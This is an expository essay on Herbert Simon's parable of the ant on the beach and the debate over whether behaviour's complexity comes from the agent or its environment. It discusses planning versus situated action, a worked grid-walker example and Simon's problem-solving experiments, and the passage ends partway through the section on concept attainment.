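# Simon's ant: how goals, plans and surroundings together shape behaviour

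## The ant on the beach and the two views it stands between

Simon's ant is a parable about where complicated behaviour comes from. An ant follows a twisting path home across a beach, and Herbert Simon asks whether the twists reflect something in the ant or something in the beach. The parable opens the third chapter of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996; first edition 1969). The chapter grew out of lectures he gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in spring 1968. Simon (born 1916) was an American social scientist who moved from studying organisations to economics and then to psychology, where he and his colleague Allen Newell wrote computer programs that imitate human problem solving.

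The same question comes up for anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Such a thing is usually called an "agent". The computer scientist Philip Agre, in *Computation and Human Experience* (1997), likes the word for its ambiguity, since robots, insects, cats and people are all agents. An agent's environment is whatever lies outside it and affects what its actions achieve. Its goal is the state its behaviour tends towards even when the obstacles differ. A plan is a representation of a course of action that the agent holds before or while acting. Goals and plans are easy to confuse, and the ant is interesting largely because it has a goal but no plan.

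### The parable

Simon begins by watching an ant on a beach shaped by wind and waves. The ant moves ahead, angles to the right to ease its climb up a steep dunelet, goes round a pebble, and stops briefly to exchange information with another ant. Simon draws its path on paper to avoid anthropomorphising its purposes. The path is a sequence of irregular, angular segments, but it is "not quite a random walk", because it has an underlying direction.

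He then shows a friend the unlabelled sketch and asks whose path it is. It might be the path of an expert skier on a steep and rocky slope, of a sloop beating upwind among islands and shoals, or, in a more abstract space, of a student searching for the proof of a theorem in geometry. Removing the label removes everything peculiar to ants (legs, antennae, nervous system) and leaves a starting point, a destination and a set of turns. If such different travellers could all have left this line, it is poor evidence about what any of them is like inside. Simon includes the geometry student because the chapter is about human thought, and he means to treat thinking as a kind of search.

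Simon writes that the ant's path is not straight because the ant has "a general sense of where home lies" but cannot foresee the obstacles in between. It can see only a short way ahead, so it deals with each obstacle when it reaches it, probing for a way around or over without much thought for the ones beyond. Simon notes that this makes it easy to trap the ant into deep detours. For example, an ant that walks into a long pocket between two ridges learns only at the far end that there is no way through.

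Simon concludes that the complexity of the path is a complexity in the surface of the beach. Another small creature with its home in the same place might well follow a very similar path, and so might a machine. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter had already built an electromechanical "turtle" that explored a room and periodically returned to its nest to recharge its batteries. Simon imagines an automaton the size of an ant, with similar legs and senses and a few rules, such as trying to climb steep slopes obliquely and trying a detour when it meets an obstacle it cannot cross. He asks how different its behaviour would be from the ant's, and responds with a hypothesis: "An ant, viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple." The apparent complexity of its behaviour over time is "largely a reflection of the complexity of the environment" around it.

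### Three claims in one story

The story contains three claims that readers often run together. The first is that the ant's track tends homeward because of something in the ant. If the nest were at the other end of the beach, the ant would set off the other way over the same sand. The second is that the track's irregular turns come from the dunelets and pebbles. On a beach raked flat, the same ant, with the same sense of home, should walk a much straighter line. The third is that the ant itself is quite simple.

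The claims about direction and irregularity together make up what we can call the intermediate view, that an agent's behaviour comes from both its internal direction and the obstacles it meets. The claim that the ant is simple, the simplicity hypothesis, is much stronger. A person could accept the intermediate view and reject the simplicity hypothesis, because pebbles would bend the path of a clever creature as well as a stupid one, and a sense of where home lies might take elaborate machinery to produce. The intermediate view does not depend on whether Simon was right to treat the winding path as evidence that the ant is simple.

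Simon limits the hypothesis to the ant "viewed as a behaving system". He grants that ants are demonstrably complex at the level of cells and molecules, but says that the truth of the hypothesis should not depend on this, because those details may be largely irrelevant to how the ant behaves towards its surroundings. The word "largely" leaves room for some complexity that belongs to the ant. He also calls the hypothesis empirical, to be tested by attributing quite simple properties to the ant's adaptive system and seeing whether they account for its behaviour on that beach or in similar places.

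Critics have mostly attacked the simplicity hypothesis. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1975) quoted it as Simon's statement of his fundamental theoretical orientation, and as a leading example of how science deliberately distorts reality and then accepts the distortion as a complete account. This is a serious charge against the claim that ants, and later people, are simple, but it has little force against the narrower claim that the ant is going home and there are pebbles in the way.

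### Isolated responses and hierarchical Plans

The intermediate view lies between two extremes, which Agre describes in his account of how psychologists and computer scientists came to think about action. The first is a strict behaviourism, in which the organised nature of activity results from "isolated responses to isolated stimuli". The second is the view that people's activity is organised as it is because they are executing mental structures that already have that organisation. Agre attributes the second view to George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, whose book *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960) became the most pervasive early influence on the computational theory of action.

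*Images and Plans*, the opening chapter of Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960), describes the dispute as it stood at the time. The reflex theorists modelled behaviour on the physiologist's reflex arc and used Pavlov's discoveries to explain how experience forms new reflexes. In the purest version of this view, each response has its own trigger, and actions follow a particular order only because their triggers arrived in that order. The neuropsychologist Karl Lashley argued in 1951 that such chains could not account for fluent speech. He proposed instead that central activity in the brain determines the order of a complex sequence beforehand. Agre (1997), in the chapter *Planning and improvisation*, traces the beginnings of the computational idea of a plan to this proposal.

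Psychologists such as Edward Tolman disagreed with the reflex theorists. They held that a rat builds a tentative map of its surroundings and that the map determines what it does. Miller and his co-authors sided with Tolman, but they thought no one had adequately answered Edwin Guthrie's objection that Tolman's theory left the rat "buried in thought". A map that shows the food-box does not make a rat walk to it. Something has to turn knowledge into action, and they proposed that the Plan does this.

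They capitalized the word to mark a special sense, and Agre quotes their definition. A Plan is "any hierarchical process in the organism" that can "control the order in ...". It is hierarchical because it consists of sub-Plans, which consist of still smaller ones, down to primitive steps that one may picture as single muscle movements. A creature is executing a Plan when that Plan is controlling the sequence of operations it carries out. The three authors were reasonably confident in their scientific hypothesis that a Plan is essentially the same thing as a computer program.

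In its strongest form, the planning view puts the whole structure of an action inside the agent before the action begins. Miller, Galanter and Pribram did not always hold it in that form. Shortly after comparing a Plan to a program, they let the word also cover a rough sketch with only the major headings of the outline, and in *Images and Plans* they describe how loosely people plan an ordinary day. While brushing your teeth, you decide to answer a pile of letters after lunch, but you do not list the correspondents or draft the replies. After lunch you open a letter, look something up, find a stamp, and each of these smaller activities "runs off as the situation arises". Agre takes this to mean only that the hierarchy may begin incomplete, and that the details of each step must still be filled in by the time the person executes it. He also concedes that few people are aware of having committed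 themselves to the planning view. The two extremes are useful as the ends of a scale, but it would be a mistake to assume that many people hold either one.

### Where the ant differs from each

The ant veers right at a dunelet and goes round a pebble, but each time it turns for home again. If its behaviour were a chain of isolated responses, each depending only on the obstacle in front, nothing would bring it back on course and the sketch of its path would look like a random walk. This counts only against the pure form of the reflex view. A reflex theorist could say that some constant stimulus, perhaps the direction of the light, pulls the ant homeward. According to Miller and his co-authors, the reflex school had already added to its model the "reinforcing" stimuli that follow a response, which allowed it to acknowledge behaviour that looks purposive. But once the model includes a constant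 pull towards home, the responses are no longer isolated, and the account is close to Simon's.

Unlike an ant following a fully detailed Plan, Simon's ant has no route worked out in advance. If someone moved the pebble after the ants had set out, an ant with a fixed list of turns, and no way to revise it, would swerve where the pebble used to be and bump into it in its new place. Simon's ant would swerve wherever the pebble is now, because it never had any instructions about that pebble. The deep detours also suggest that it has no planned route, since a creature that had worked out its route on a good map would not walk into a dead end.

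The version of a Plan as a rough sketch fits the ant much better. The ant could be said to have a Plan with a single heading, "go home", and to fill in the details as it goes. The two views then disagree only about whether those details come from a store of sub-Plans inside the ant or from the ground it walks on. In Simon's account, they come from both. The ant has a rule about climbing steep slopes obliquely, and the slopes of the beach determine when that rule applies.

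The ant gets home without planning a route, but it does not follow that people never plan one, and Simon did not believe that. Years later, in *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) contested the claim that planning and representation are irrelevant to everyday human activity.

Simon does not himself call his view "intermediate". He tells the parable to introduce the simplicity hypothesis, without placing it on a scale between two schools. Agre describes the two extremes in his introduction without mentioning the ant. The subject index of his book has no entry for it either, but he discusses Simon in many places, so the ant may still appear. His own alternative to the planning view is that people continually redecide what to do, with plans as one resource among many. He offers this as a replacement, not a compromise. In the planning view, as Agre describes it, the world is basically hostile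 and life is a series of problems to solve. Simon's beach, with its dunelets and pockets, is also on the hostile side. Agre instead thinks the familiar world is basically benign and gives people enough support to get by without much forethought.

*Plans and Situated Actions*, which the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1985) wrote at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, contains a still closer parallel to the ant. It opens with a passage from Gerald Berreman comparing two ways of navigating the open sea. The European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. If something unexpected happens, he first alters the plan and then responds. The Trukese navigator, from the Pacific islands of Truk, has an objective but no charted course. He steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the side of the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe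 his route. He closely resembles the ant, but Suchman does not place him between two views. She presents two alternative views of human action and holds that "the essential nature of situated action, however planned or unplanned, is Trukese". Situated action is her term for action that people work out moment by moment in their circumstances. Her view goes further than the parable because it implies that the European with his chart is improvising too.

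### Inner and outer environment

Simon remarks that he could have reached his hypothesis without the ant, as a corollary of his first chapter's account of artificial things, which are things people make to serve a purpose. Whether such a thing serves its purpose depends on the relation among the goal, the character of the thing, and the surroundings in which it works. His example is a clock. A sundial tells the time better in Phoenix than in Boston and is useless during an Arctic winter. A clock on a pitching ship needs delicate properties that would be wasted on land. Simon calls the substance and organisation of the thing its inner environment, and its surroundings its outer environment. He regards the thing itself as the interface, or meeting point, between the two.

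Simon applies the same division to living creatures and to firms, and he is interested in how much one can predict while knowing almost nothing about the inside. A person looking at a snowy landscape can guess that the animals there will be white, knowing only that they are often hostile to one another, that they guide themselves by sight, and that selection or something like it has adapted them to the place. An economist who knows only that a firm maximises profit can often say how its prices will respond to a new sales tax. Both predictions rely on the goal and the outer environment, with minimal assumptions about the inner one. The claim that the ant's turns come from the beach is a special case of this.

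But Simon acknowledges that the method has a limit. Adaptation is often imperfect, and then properties of the inner environment "show through". A bridge in ordinary use is just a level surface for vehicles, and we learn about its materials only when somebody overloads it. Similarly, someone watching an electric motor learns about its task as long as the motor reverses as quickly as the task requires, and learns about the motor itself when it can't keep up.

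The deep detours show that, even on Simon's own account, the track depends on the ant as well as the ground. A creature that could see further would have gone round the pocket in the beach, so the detour is evidence of how short a distance the ant can see as well as of the shape of the sand.

It is also somewhat unclear what counts as outer. Agre and Horswill (1997), in *Lifeworld Analysis*, observe that a person's environment starts where the person ends, perhaps at the skin, but has no clear outer limit, since it includes even a distant event that reaches them by telephone. They add that in Newell and Simon's early work on problem solving, the "task environment" is the world as it makes a difference to a particular agent. Two agents with different senses and possible actions therefore have different task environments, even when their physical surroundings and goals are identical. A pebble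 that forces an ant to detour makes no difference to a gull. The complexity Simon finds in the beach is at the scale of an ant, and he is careful to say that another *small* creature might follow a similar path.

Surroundings can also help an agent. Agre and Horswill go back to Simon's *Administrative Behavior* (1947), where he argued that organisations thrive despite their members' limited reasoning because they give each member a structured environment in which that reasoning is good enough. Division of labour makes up for a person's inability to master many tasks, and fixed procedures save people from having to invent their own. Simon therefore had the idea that a limited agent can do well in the right surroundings some twenty years before he wrote about the ant on the beach.

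### From the ant to the human being

Simon's real subject is people. After stating his hypothesis about the ant, he repeats it about them. The 1981 edition of the chapter, *The Psychology of Thinking*, refers to "a man"; by 1996 the wording had changed to human beings. The hypothesis is that people, too, are quite simple when viewed as behaving systems, and that the apparent complexity of their behaviour over time largely reflects the environment in which they find themselves.

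Simon then qualifies the hypothesis in two ways. First, he limits the discussion to thinking and leaves out the whole person with "glands and viscera". He believes the hypothesis holds for the whole person too, but thinks it prudent to divide the difficulties at the outset. The second qualification concerns memory. People store a great deal of information that suitable stimuli can call up, and Simon proposes to view it "less as part of the organism than as part of the environment" to which the organism adapts.

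Simon argues that a thinking person is an adaptive system whose goals define the interface between an inner environment and an outer environment that includes the contents of memory. To the extent that the person adapts well, Simon expects behaviour to reflect the outer environment in the light of those goals, and to reveal only a few intrinsic limits of the physiological machinery that makes thought possible. He counts everything else in thinking and problem solving as artificial, meaning that people learn it and can improve on it by inventing better methods and storing them in memory.

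Restricting the hypothesis to thinking only narrows its topic, but treating memory as part of the environment changes what it says. The ant's environment was sand and pebbles, and the boundary was roughly the surface of its body, whereas a human being's boundary is now somewhere inside the head. If two people attempt the same algebra problem and one remembers a formula that the other never learned, they will behave quite differently. Most observers would attribute this to a difference between the two people, but Simon would attribute it largely to a difference between their environments. When he calls human beings simple, he excludes nearly everything they know, and critics dispute whether he is entitled to do so.

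## What the parable can prove: the argument and a worked example

Simon's justification for calling ants and people simple depends on an argument he makes in his first chapter, before he introduces the ant. He claims that when an adaptive system's inner environment is well designed, its behaviour "takes on the shape of the task environment", so we can predict it by asking only how a rationally designed system would behave in the same circumstances.

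He illustrates this with a planing machine from a 1919 patent. An electric motor drives the machine's bed back and forth, and two lugs on the bed work a lever that reverses the motor at each end of the stroke. The time between reversals depends on the distance between the lugs, so moving a lug would change a graph of the motor's direction over time, even with the same motor.

### The argument in steps

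The reasoning that leads from such machines to the ant goes roughly like this:

1. An adaptive system has goals, and it adjusts its behaviour to its surroundings so as to reach them.
2. As far as the adjustment succeeds, the goals and the surroundings settle what the system does.
3. The system's inner make-up shows only where the adjustment reaches its limits.
4. Ants, and people when they think, adjust well most of the time and have few limits that matter.
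5. So the complexity of their behaviour over time is mostly complexity in their surroundings.
6. So an ant or a person, viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple.

Simon offers his unnumbered steps as reasons for "assigning some a priori probability to the hypothesis of simplicity", not as a proof. He then looks for evidence in experiments on human thinking. The argument is good enough for that modest purpose but not for much more, because some of its steps hold only for some systems and the conclusion about simplicity does not follow from the rest.

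Well-adapted behaviour does not always reflect its surroundings. A good ship's chronometer keeps the same time in a storm as in harbour, so you can't learn about the sea by watching its hands. Its behaviour is simple, although its surroundings are complicated and its machinery is delicate. Simon discusses this case as an advantage of good design. He notes that a system can become independent of its surroundings through passive insulation, feedback that corrects errors, or prediction of disturbances.

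The ant turns to get around pebbles but still tends homeward, much as the chronometer keeps time despite the waves. Simon's rules about steep slopes and detours do not explain this steadiness, so if anything inside the ant is elaborate, a likely candidate is the mechanism that keeps it heading home.

It is also unclear where the goal belongs. In the chapter on thinking, Simon says that people's goals define the interface between inner and outer. In the chapter on economics, he says that the goal of maximising profit "fully defines the firm's inner environment". If a goal is part of the inner environment, then every step the ant takes towards home shows something inner, not only the steps where it reaches a limit. Simon also draws the boundary in different places. In the economics chapter he draws it at the businessman's skin, with the factory outside and the brain inside, but in the chapter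 on thinking he moves the contents of memory outside. Each boundary may suit its problem, but how much behaviour comes from "outside" depends on which one he uses.

The claim that ants adjust well could easily become impossible to refute, because an observer could attribute every sensible turn to the beach and every foolish one to a limit of the ant. Simon guards against this by requiring that the limits be few and stay essentially the same from task to task. He offers evidence of this for people, but only the story for the ant.

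The argument is weakest in its conclusion that the ant is simple. If behaviour reveals little about what is inside an agent, it also reveals little about whether the inside is simple. Simon himself points out that quite different inner environments can reach similar goals in similar surroundings, and his examples are aeroplanes and birds, dolphins and tuna, and clocks driven by weights and by batteries. Someone who knows only that a clock keeps good time cannot tell whether it runs on weights or a battery, or how many parts it has.

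The imagined automaton has the same weakness. If somebody built it and it walked like the ant, this would show that a few rules are enough to produce such a walk, but not that the ant has only those rules. In the parable, the ant also stops to exchange information with another ant. A drawing of its path cannot show this exchange, and an automaton with rules only for slopes and obstacles could not take part in one.

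Simon can reply that he calls the ant simple only "as a behaving system". On this reading, his hypothesis is that we can explain the ant's behaviour without mentioning much inner structure. That is sensible, but it covers everything the ant does in a range of places, so one path on one beach could never establish it. According to an article in Scientific American, Simon's idea allowed scientists to look for simple explanations of insect behaviour without assuming a human-like intelligence. The article adds that researchers generally avoid looking for human abilities in insects, probably because of assumptions about tiny brains. Looking for the simplest explanation first is reasonable, but a researcher who stops after finding one has not ruled out the others.

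The argument has a similar gap when Simon moves from ants to people. Weizenbaum complained that by substituting "man" for "ant", Simon turned the presumed irrelevance of an ant's microscopic details into the irrelevance of a person's whole inner environment. This is not quite fair, since Simon keeps some inner limits and treats memory as part of the outer environment without dismissing it. But even if the ant's cells make no difference to how it walks home, that is not evidence about what affects people's behaviour. The hypothesis about people needs its own evidence, as Simon accepted.

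### A walker on a grid

To make the argument easier to check, imagine a walker on a grid where (x, y) means column x, counting east, and row y, counting north. The walker starts at (0,0). It steps east if the cell to its east is free and otherwise steps north, and it stops when it reaches column 10. On bare ground it takes ten steps east without turning.

Pebbles now lie on the cells (3,0), (3,1), (6,2), (8,3) and (8,4). The walker goes two cells east, meets the pebbles in column 3, and climbs to row 2. It then goes east to column 5, climbs one row to pass the pebble at (6,2), goes east to column 7, climbs two more rows, and finishes at (10,5). With E for a step east and N for a step north, the path is EENNEEENEENNEEE, which has six turns. So far the example agrees with Simon, because the walker followed the same rule on both grounds and the pebbles caused the change from no turns to six.

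But two quite different walkers could leave the same track. One of them carries a stored list of the fifteen letters and senses nothing. The other has a map of the ground and plans its whole route before it starts. It finds the shortest routes made of steps east and north, and among equally short ones it takes the route that goes east soonest. On the ground with five pebbles, all three walkers produce the same fifteen letters, although the planner needs a map and a method of search and the walker with the list needs neither. They come apart only when the ground changes:

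| Walker | Five pebbles | Pebble at (6,2) removed | Extra pebble at (5,3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 6 turns | 2 turns | stuck at (5,2) |
| Follows a stored list | 6 turns | 6 turns | stuck at (5,2) |
| Plans from a map | 6 turns | 2 turns | 6 turns, arrives |

Removing the pebble at (6,2) shows which walker is following a stored list, but it does not distinguish the rule-follower from the planner, since both take EENNEEEEEEEE. Removing this one pebble of the five also eliminates four of the six turns, because a walker that can stay in row 2 never meets the pebbles in column 8. So even the ground's contribution does not divide neatly among the pebbles.

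On the ground with five pebbles, a planner built to turn as little as possible would go five cells north and then ten east. That route takes the same fifteen steps but has only one turn. The six-turn path therefore results from both the pebbles and a policy of going east whenever possible.

The extra pebble at (5,3) stops the rule-follower but not the planner. When the rule-follower reaches (5,2), pebbles block it to the east and north, and it has no other move. Letting it step back west does not help, because the cell east of (4,2) is free and the rule sends it straight back, so it shuttles between the two cells forever. If it could also remember that (5,2) is a dead end and treat the cell as blocked, it would get through in seventeen steps, with seven turns. The planner avoids the dead end. An agent therefore needs memory or foresight when the step that looks best from nearby leads into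 a dead end.

This is a small example of what the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called the law of requisite variety. Seth explains in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis* that only variation in the agent can cope with variation in the environment. The rule-follower has two responses, which are enough as long as it can go east or north from every cell. The pebble at (5,3) creates a situation for which it has no response. How simple an agent can be and still get home therefore depends on the obstacles it meets.

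The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith goes further and argues that the function of cognition is to deal with environmental complexity. Seth stresses that this makes a complex environment necessary for cognition but not sufficient. Godfrey-Smith adds that the distant conditions that matter to the agent must vary, while their relation to something it can observe must stay stable. On the grid, a walker that senses only nearby cells gains from foresight only if something near it reliably indicates a dead end further on.

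Simon could accept all this. In his terms, the extra pebble makes the environment taxing enough to reveal the walker's limits. But he would also have to accept that the ant's successes on an easy beach are poor evidence that it is simple, since a planner would succeed there too.

### Dividing the turns between ground and goal

When Simon attributes the complexity "largely" to the environment, he seems to be making a claim about shares. The grid shows why such shares are hard to fix. Give the original walker a different goal, so that it steps north if the next cell is free and otherwise east, and stops at row 10. None of the five pebbles lies in its way, so it makes no turns on either ground. The four counts are:

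| Goal | Bare ground | Five pebbles |
|---|---|---|
| East | 0 turns | 6 turns |
| North | 0 turns | 0 turns |

The usual way to divide up such variation is to square each count's difference from the average and add up the squares. Here the average is 1.5 turns and the squares add up to 27. The bare ground averages 0 turns and the pebbled ground 3, so each is 1.5 away from the overall average. Squaring 1.5 and multiplying by the four cells gives 9 for the ground. The two goals also average 3 and 0, which gives another 9. The remaining 9 belongs to the interaction between ground and goal, because pebbles produce turns only for a walker heading east. For the same reason, no share can usefully be assigned to the environment alone.

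These shares depend on which grounds are compared and what is measured. Suppose the pebbled ground also had pebbles at (0,3), (1,3), (2,6), (3,8) and (4,8), which mirror the original five. The northbound walker would then make six turns as well, and the eastbound walker's path would not change. The total variation would be 36, all of it attributed to the ground. If we measured the column where each walk ended instead of the number of turns, all the variation on the original two grounds would be attributed to the goal, because eastbound walkers always finish in column 10 and northbound walkers in column 0.

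Simon could fairly reply that he is discussing one ant with one home, and asking why its path bends in some places and not in others. With the goal fixed at "east", the ground accounts for all the difference between no turns and six. But this reply depends on holding the goal fixed, so it does not show that behaviour in general depends mostly on the environment.

### Complexity depends on the description

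The argument also assumes that the path's complexity is a definite quantity that must come from somewhere. Simon (1962) had already given a reason to doubt this in *The Architecture of Complexity*, where he wrote that how complex a structure is "depends critically upon the way in which we describe it". He distinguished descriptions of a state from descriptions of a process. For example, a circle can be described as a state, the set of points at an equal distance from a given point, or by the process of fixing one arm of a compass and turning the other all the way round.

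The path on the grid allows the same choice. One can write out its fifteen letters, or write "east if free, otherwise north, until column 10" and list the five pebbles. The path adds no information for someone who already has the rule and the list of pebbles. Simon could welcome this, because the rule is short and most of the remaining description is about the ground. But the walker with the stored list also has a short rule, "take the next step on the list", and a long string of data, which is inside the walker. So dividing a description into a short rule and a long list does not show whether the list describes the ground or is stored in the walker.

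A standard, more precise measure of an object's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates a full description of it. Olifer (2017), in *Generating behavioral acts of predetermined apparent complexity*, applies this measure to records of what an agent senses and does. No procedure can calculate it exactly for every object, so Olifer estimates it by compressing the record with an ordinary file-compression program. A file of 1,024 zero bytes shrinks to 35 bytes, while a random file of the same length grows to 1,053.

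Olifer then makes an adjustment that matters for the ant. He takes the average complexity of an act's instances and subtracts the logarithm of the number of different instances that would count as the same act. He compares two sets of 1,024-byte records. In one set, half the bits are random. In the other, those bits follow a repeating pattern. The random records compress to about 520 bytes and the patterned ones to about 43, so a random record looks far more complex. But there are 2 to the power 4,096 acceptable random records and only 16 patterned ones. After the subtraction, the random act has a complexity of 63 bits and the patterned act 343.

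A winding walk home may be like the random act. The line on Simon's paper is hard to describe, but many other winding lines would have got the ant home equally well, and allowing for them makes the act of going home less complex. This supports Simon's suspicion that the drawing makes the ant look more complicated than it is. It also means that an act's measured complexity depends on what one records and which variations one accepts. Olifer's study leaves out explicit interactions between agent and environment, so his measure cannot be used to tell how much of an act's complexity comes from each.

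### Obstacles for a particular body

In *Une fourmi sur la plage*, Volken (2001) asks the reader to imagine Simon's ant ten times larger but otherwise identical. Its path over the same beach would be much smoother, and an ant a hundred times larger would walk in an almost perfectly straight line. Volken concludes that the complexity of behaviour depends on the agent's bodily form, its size relative to the grain of the ground, and the chance features of the particular place. He holds that studying the ant or the beach alone would not reveal this complexity.

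The grid gives the same result if we replace the two goals in the table with two bodies and send both east. One is a short-legged walker that must go round pebbles, and the other is a long-legged walker that steps over them. As before, the counts are 0, 6, 0 and 0, and the variation splits into three equal parts. Legs are part of the agent, yet changing them alters what counts as rough ground. Gallagher and Mastrogiorgio quote a similar remark from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), that ants' six legs and their size determine how they interact just as much as the information stored in their brains.

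The senses matter in the same way. Seth uses the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt* for the features of the world that can act as stimuli for a given creature, which is close to Newell and Simon's idea of a task environment. The *Umwelt* may be much simpler than the scene an observer describes. Seth reports that a cricketer running to catch a ball can use one quantity, the tangent of the angle at which he looks up at the ball, although he appears to face a hard problem in mechanics. If he runs so that the tangent's acceleration stays at zero, he will meet the ball before it reaches the ground.

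The parable already contains part of Simon's reply, since his automaton resembles the ant in size, legs and senses. He can treat body, senses and goal as given and ask what else the agent needs. This answers the objection, but it has a drawback. A description of the beach can explain the path only if it describes the beach as it is for an ant, so it presents some facts about the ant as facts about the sand.

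### A beach with no features

If the turns come from the beach, it is unclear what the ant would do on a perfectly featureless surface. It might stay still, wander at random, or fall into a rigid pattern such as walking in circles. Raking the sand flat removes the obstacles, but a featureless surface also lacks the cues the ant uses to tell where home is. The walker on the bare grid has a rule that refers to east, and it can follow that rule and go straight only because we have given it a way to tell where east is.

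Simon could answer that a blank surface is an extreme case of a badly matched environment, where he would expect the ant's inner properties to show. Such a surface would be a useful test of his hypothesis, because any elaborate pattern in the path would have to come from the ant. Experiments with real ants on flat ground come close to this test.

Langton's ant, a well-known computer model named after the computer scientist Christopher Langton, complicates the matter. The ant starts on a grid of white squares. It turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then switches the square's colour before moving on. Its first four moves bring it back to its starting square, which is now black, so it turns left for the first time. Its track soon becomes highly irregular, and it settles into a repeating diagonal course only after about ten thousand steps. Serendip Studio's *Exploring Emergence*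 uses the model to suggest that sophisticated behaviour does not require long or complex instructions.

This supports the idea that a simple agent can leave a complex path, but it also shows that a complex path doesn't require complex ground at the start, since the grid was blank. Simon could reply that the grid was no longer blank after the first step, though all its complexity came from the ant's own earlier moves. His phrase about the environment in which an ant "finds itself" fits ground that was there before the ant arrived better than ground that an agent has made and later has to cross.

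### Volken on agents and behaviour

Volken argues that an observer has to separate an agent from its surroundings before treating them as two things that affect each other. Someone studying how a parliament reaches decisions may see its two chambers as the agents, someone studying one chamber may see coalitions, and someone studying a coalition may see individual members. What counts as the environment changes with each choice, and a group of agents can be the environment of one of its members, so an anthill and a single ant have different surroundings even on the same beach.

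Volken also defines an agent more strictly than Simon does. For Volken, an agent adapts but also has enough independence to take initiatives, so an outside observer cannot fully predict its behaviour from the system around it. By this standard, an ant whose path merely reflected the beach would hardly be an agent. Simon's argument needs only an ant that has a goal and adjusts its course, and the path of such an ant could still be predictable to an observer with a good map.

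Small changes inside an agent can greatly change its observable behaviour. Volken takes an example from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, who imagined vehicles with two light sensors, each wired to speed up a motor. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the vehicle swerves away from a lamp and appears timid. If the wires cross, it charges at the lamp and appears aggressive. The vehicles are very simple, as Simon would expect, but the difference in behaviour comes entirely from the wiring, because the lamp, sensors and motors are the same in both cases.

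Behaviour can also be explained in several ways, which Volken illustrates with a driver who stops at a red light. The immediate explanation is a rule that connects a red light with the brake pedal. Other explanations include the driver's having learned the rule, the history by which societies came to use red lights, and the driver's wish to avoid an accident or trouble with the police. Simon's account of the ant consists almost entirely of an immediate rule and a purpose. But an ant may also have learned that some obstacles hide others, so a wide detour is best. Two ants with the same home would then take different paths over the same sand because of their pasts. If Simon treated the ant's memory as he treats human memory, he would count this difference in their pasts as a difference in their environments.

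Finally, Volken separates explaining a path from predicting it. On a real beach, someone who knew the ant's rules and had a detailed survey of the obstacles at its scale could explain each bend afterwards, even if nobody could have predicted it. On the grid, the path can be both explained and predicted, because the map is complete and the rule is known. Simon's predictions from goals and surroundings alone are coarse, such as white fur in the Arctic or a firm's new prices after a sales tax. The corresponding prediction for the ant is that its track will end at the nest, which leaves the individual turns unpredicted.

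## Experiments on human problem solving

Simon looks to psychology laboratory experiments for his evidence about people. The tasks are small enough that an experimenter can describe them completely, work out how a perfect solver would proceed, and see where people fall short. If people are as simple as Simon thinks, the same few limits should explain their shortfalls in very different tasks, and the task should explain nearly everything else they do.

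### A sum written in letters

Simon starts with a type of puzzle that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced into research on problem solving in 1958, and that Simon and Newell later studied at length:

```
  DONALD
+ GERALD
--------
  ROBERT
```

Each letter stands for a different digit, and the digits must make the sum correct. The solver knows from the start that D is 5.

The crudest method is to try every way of matching ten digits to ten letters. There are 3,628,800 ways, or 362,880 once D is known. Simon estimates that a program taking a tenth of a second over each would need about ten hours, or one hour with D known. (Both figures are ten times too low, but the error does not affect his argument.) A person taking a minute over each would need about three years of forty-hour weeks even with D given, and would soon lose track. Simon points out that we can rule this method out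 for people by assuming only that they do simple arithmetic in seconds rather than thousandths of a second, do one step at a time, and cannot store large amounts of new information in an instant.

A better method is to assign digits one letter at a time, working from the right, and to abandon a set of choices as soon as it leads to a contradiction. For example, if T were 1, the right-hand column would be wrong, because 5 + 5 ends in 0. The solver can then drop all 40,320 assignments in which T is 1. Simon's search tree for this method has 68 branches, and he thinks ten minutes with paper and pencil should be enough.

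The best method hardly searches at all. The solver goes to whichever column is most nearly settled and works out what must follow. Counting columns from the right:

1. Column 1 is 5 + 5, so T is 0 and 1 carries into column 2.
2. Column 2 is L + L + 1, which is odd, so R is odd.
3. Column 6 is 5 + G, perhaps with a carry, so R is greater than 5. It must be 7 or 9.
4. Column 5 adds E to O and gets O back. This can happen only if E is 0, or if E is 9 and 1 carries in. T is already 0, so E is 9, which leaves 7 for R.
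5. Column 3 is A + A and ends in 9, so 1 must carry in and A is 4. That carry comes from column 2, where L + L + 1 must therefore be 17, so L is 8.
6. Column 5 carries 1 into column 6, so 5 + G + 1 is 7 and G is 1.

The digits 2, 3 and 6 remain for N, B and O. Simon leaves the six possible arrangements to trial and error, but only one works in column 4, where N + 7 has to end in B. So N is 6, B is 3 and O is 2, and the sum is 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970.

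The solver jumps from column 2 to column 6, then to 5, then back to 3. This order looks erratic, like the ant's path, but each jump goes to a column where something new can be deduced. Simon concludes that once the solver had chosen a strategy, the course of the search "depended only on the structure of the problem". Someone watching could learn which strategy the solver was using and perhaps something about the solver's memory and speed, but almost nothing about the solver's nervous system.

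How much searching somebody does depends on both their strategy and the puzzle. The same puzzle leaves 362,880 possibilities to test under the first method, 68 branches under the second and six arrangements under the third, but the third method saves less work on CROSS + ROADS = DANGER. Simon reports that people do use different strategies, and that those with more experience of mathematics use more sophisticated ones. Apart from that, he says, the only human characteristic that shows strongly is a small short-term memory. People get into trouble because they forget where they are, what they have already tried, and which assignments they had only assumed. He offers this as a general observation, without counts of subjects or errors.

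### Finding a rule from examples

In experiments on concept attainment, the subject sees a series of cards with designs that vary in features such as shape, colour and size. The experimenter has chosen a concept, such as "yellow". The subject says whether each card is an instance of it, and the experimenter says "Right" or "Wrong". Simon considers the simplest version, in which each feature has two values and only one feature determines the concept.

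Eight features give sixteen possible concepts. The first card rules out half of them, whatever the subject answers, and each later card rules out about half of those that remain. A subject who kept track of the remaining concepts would therefore need about four cards, and doubling the number of features would add only about one more.

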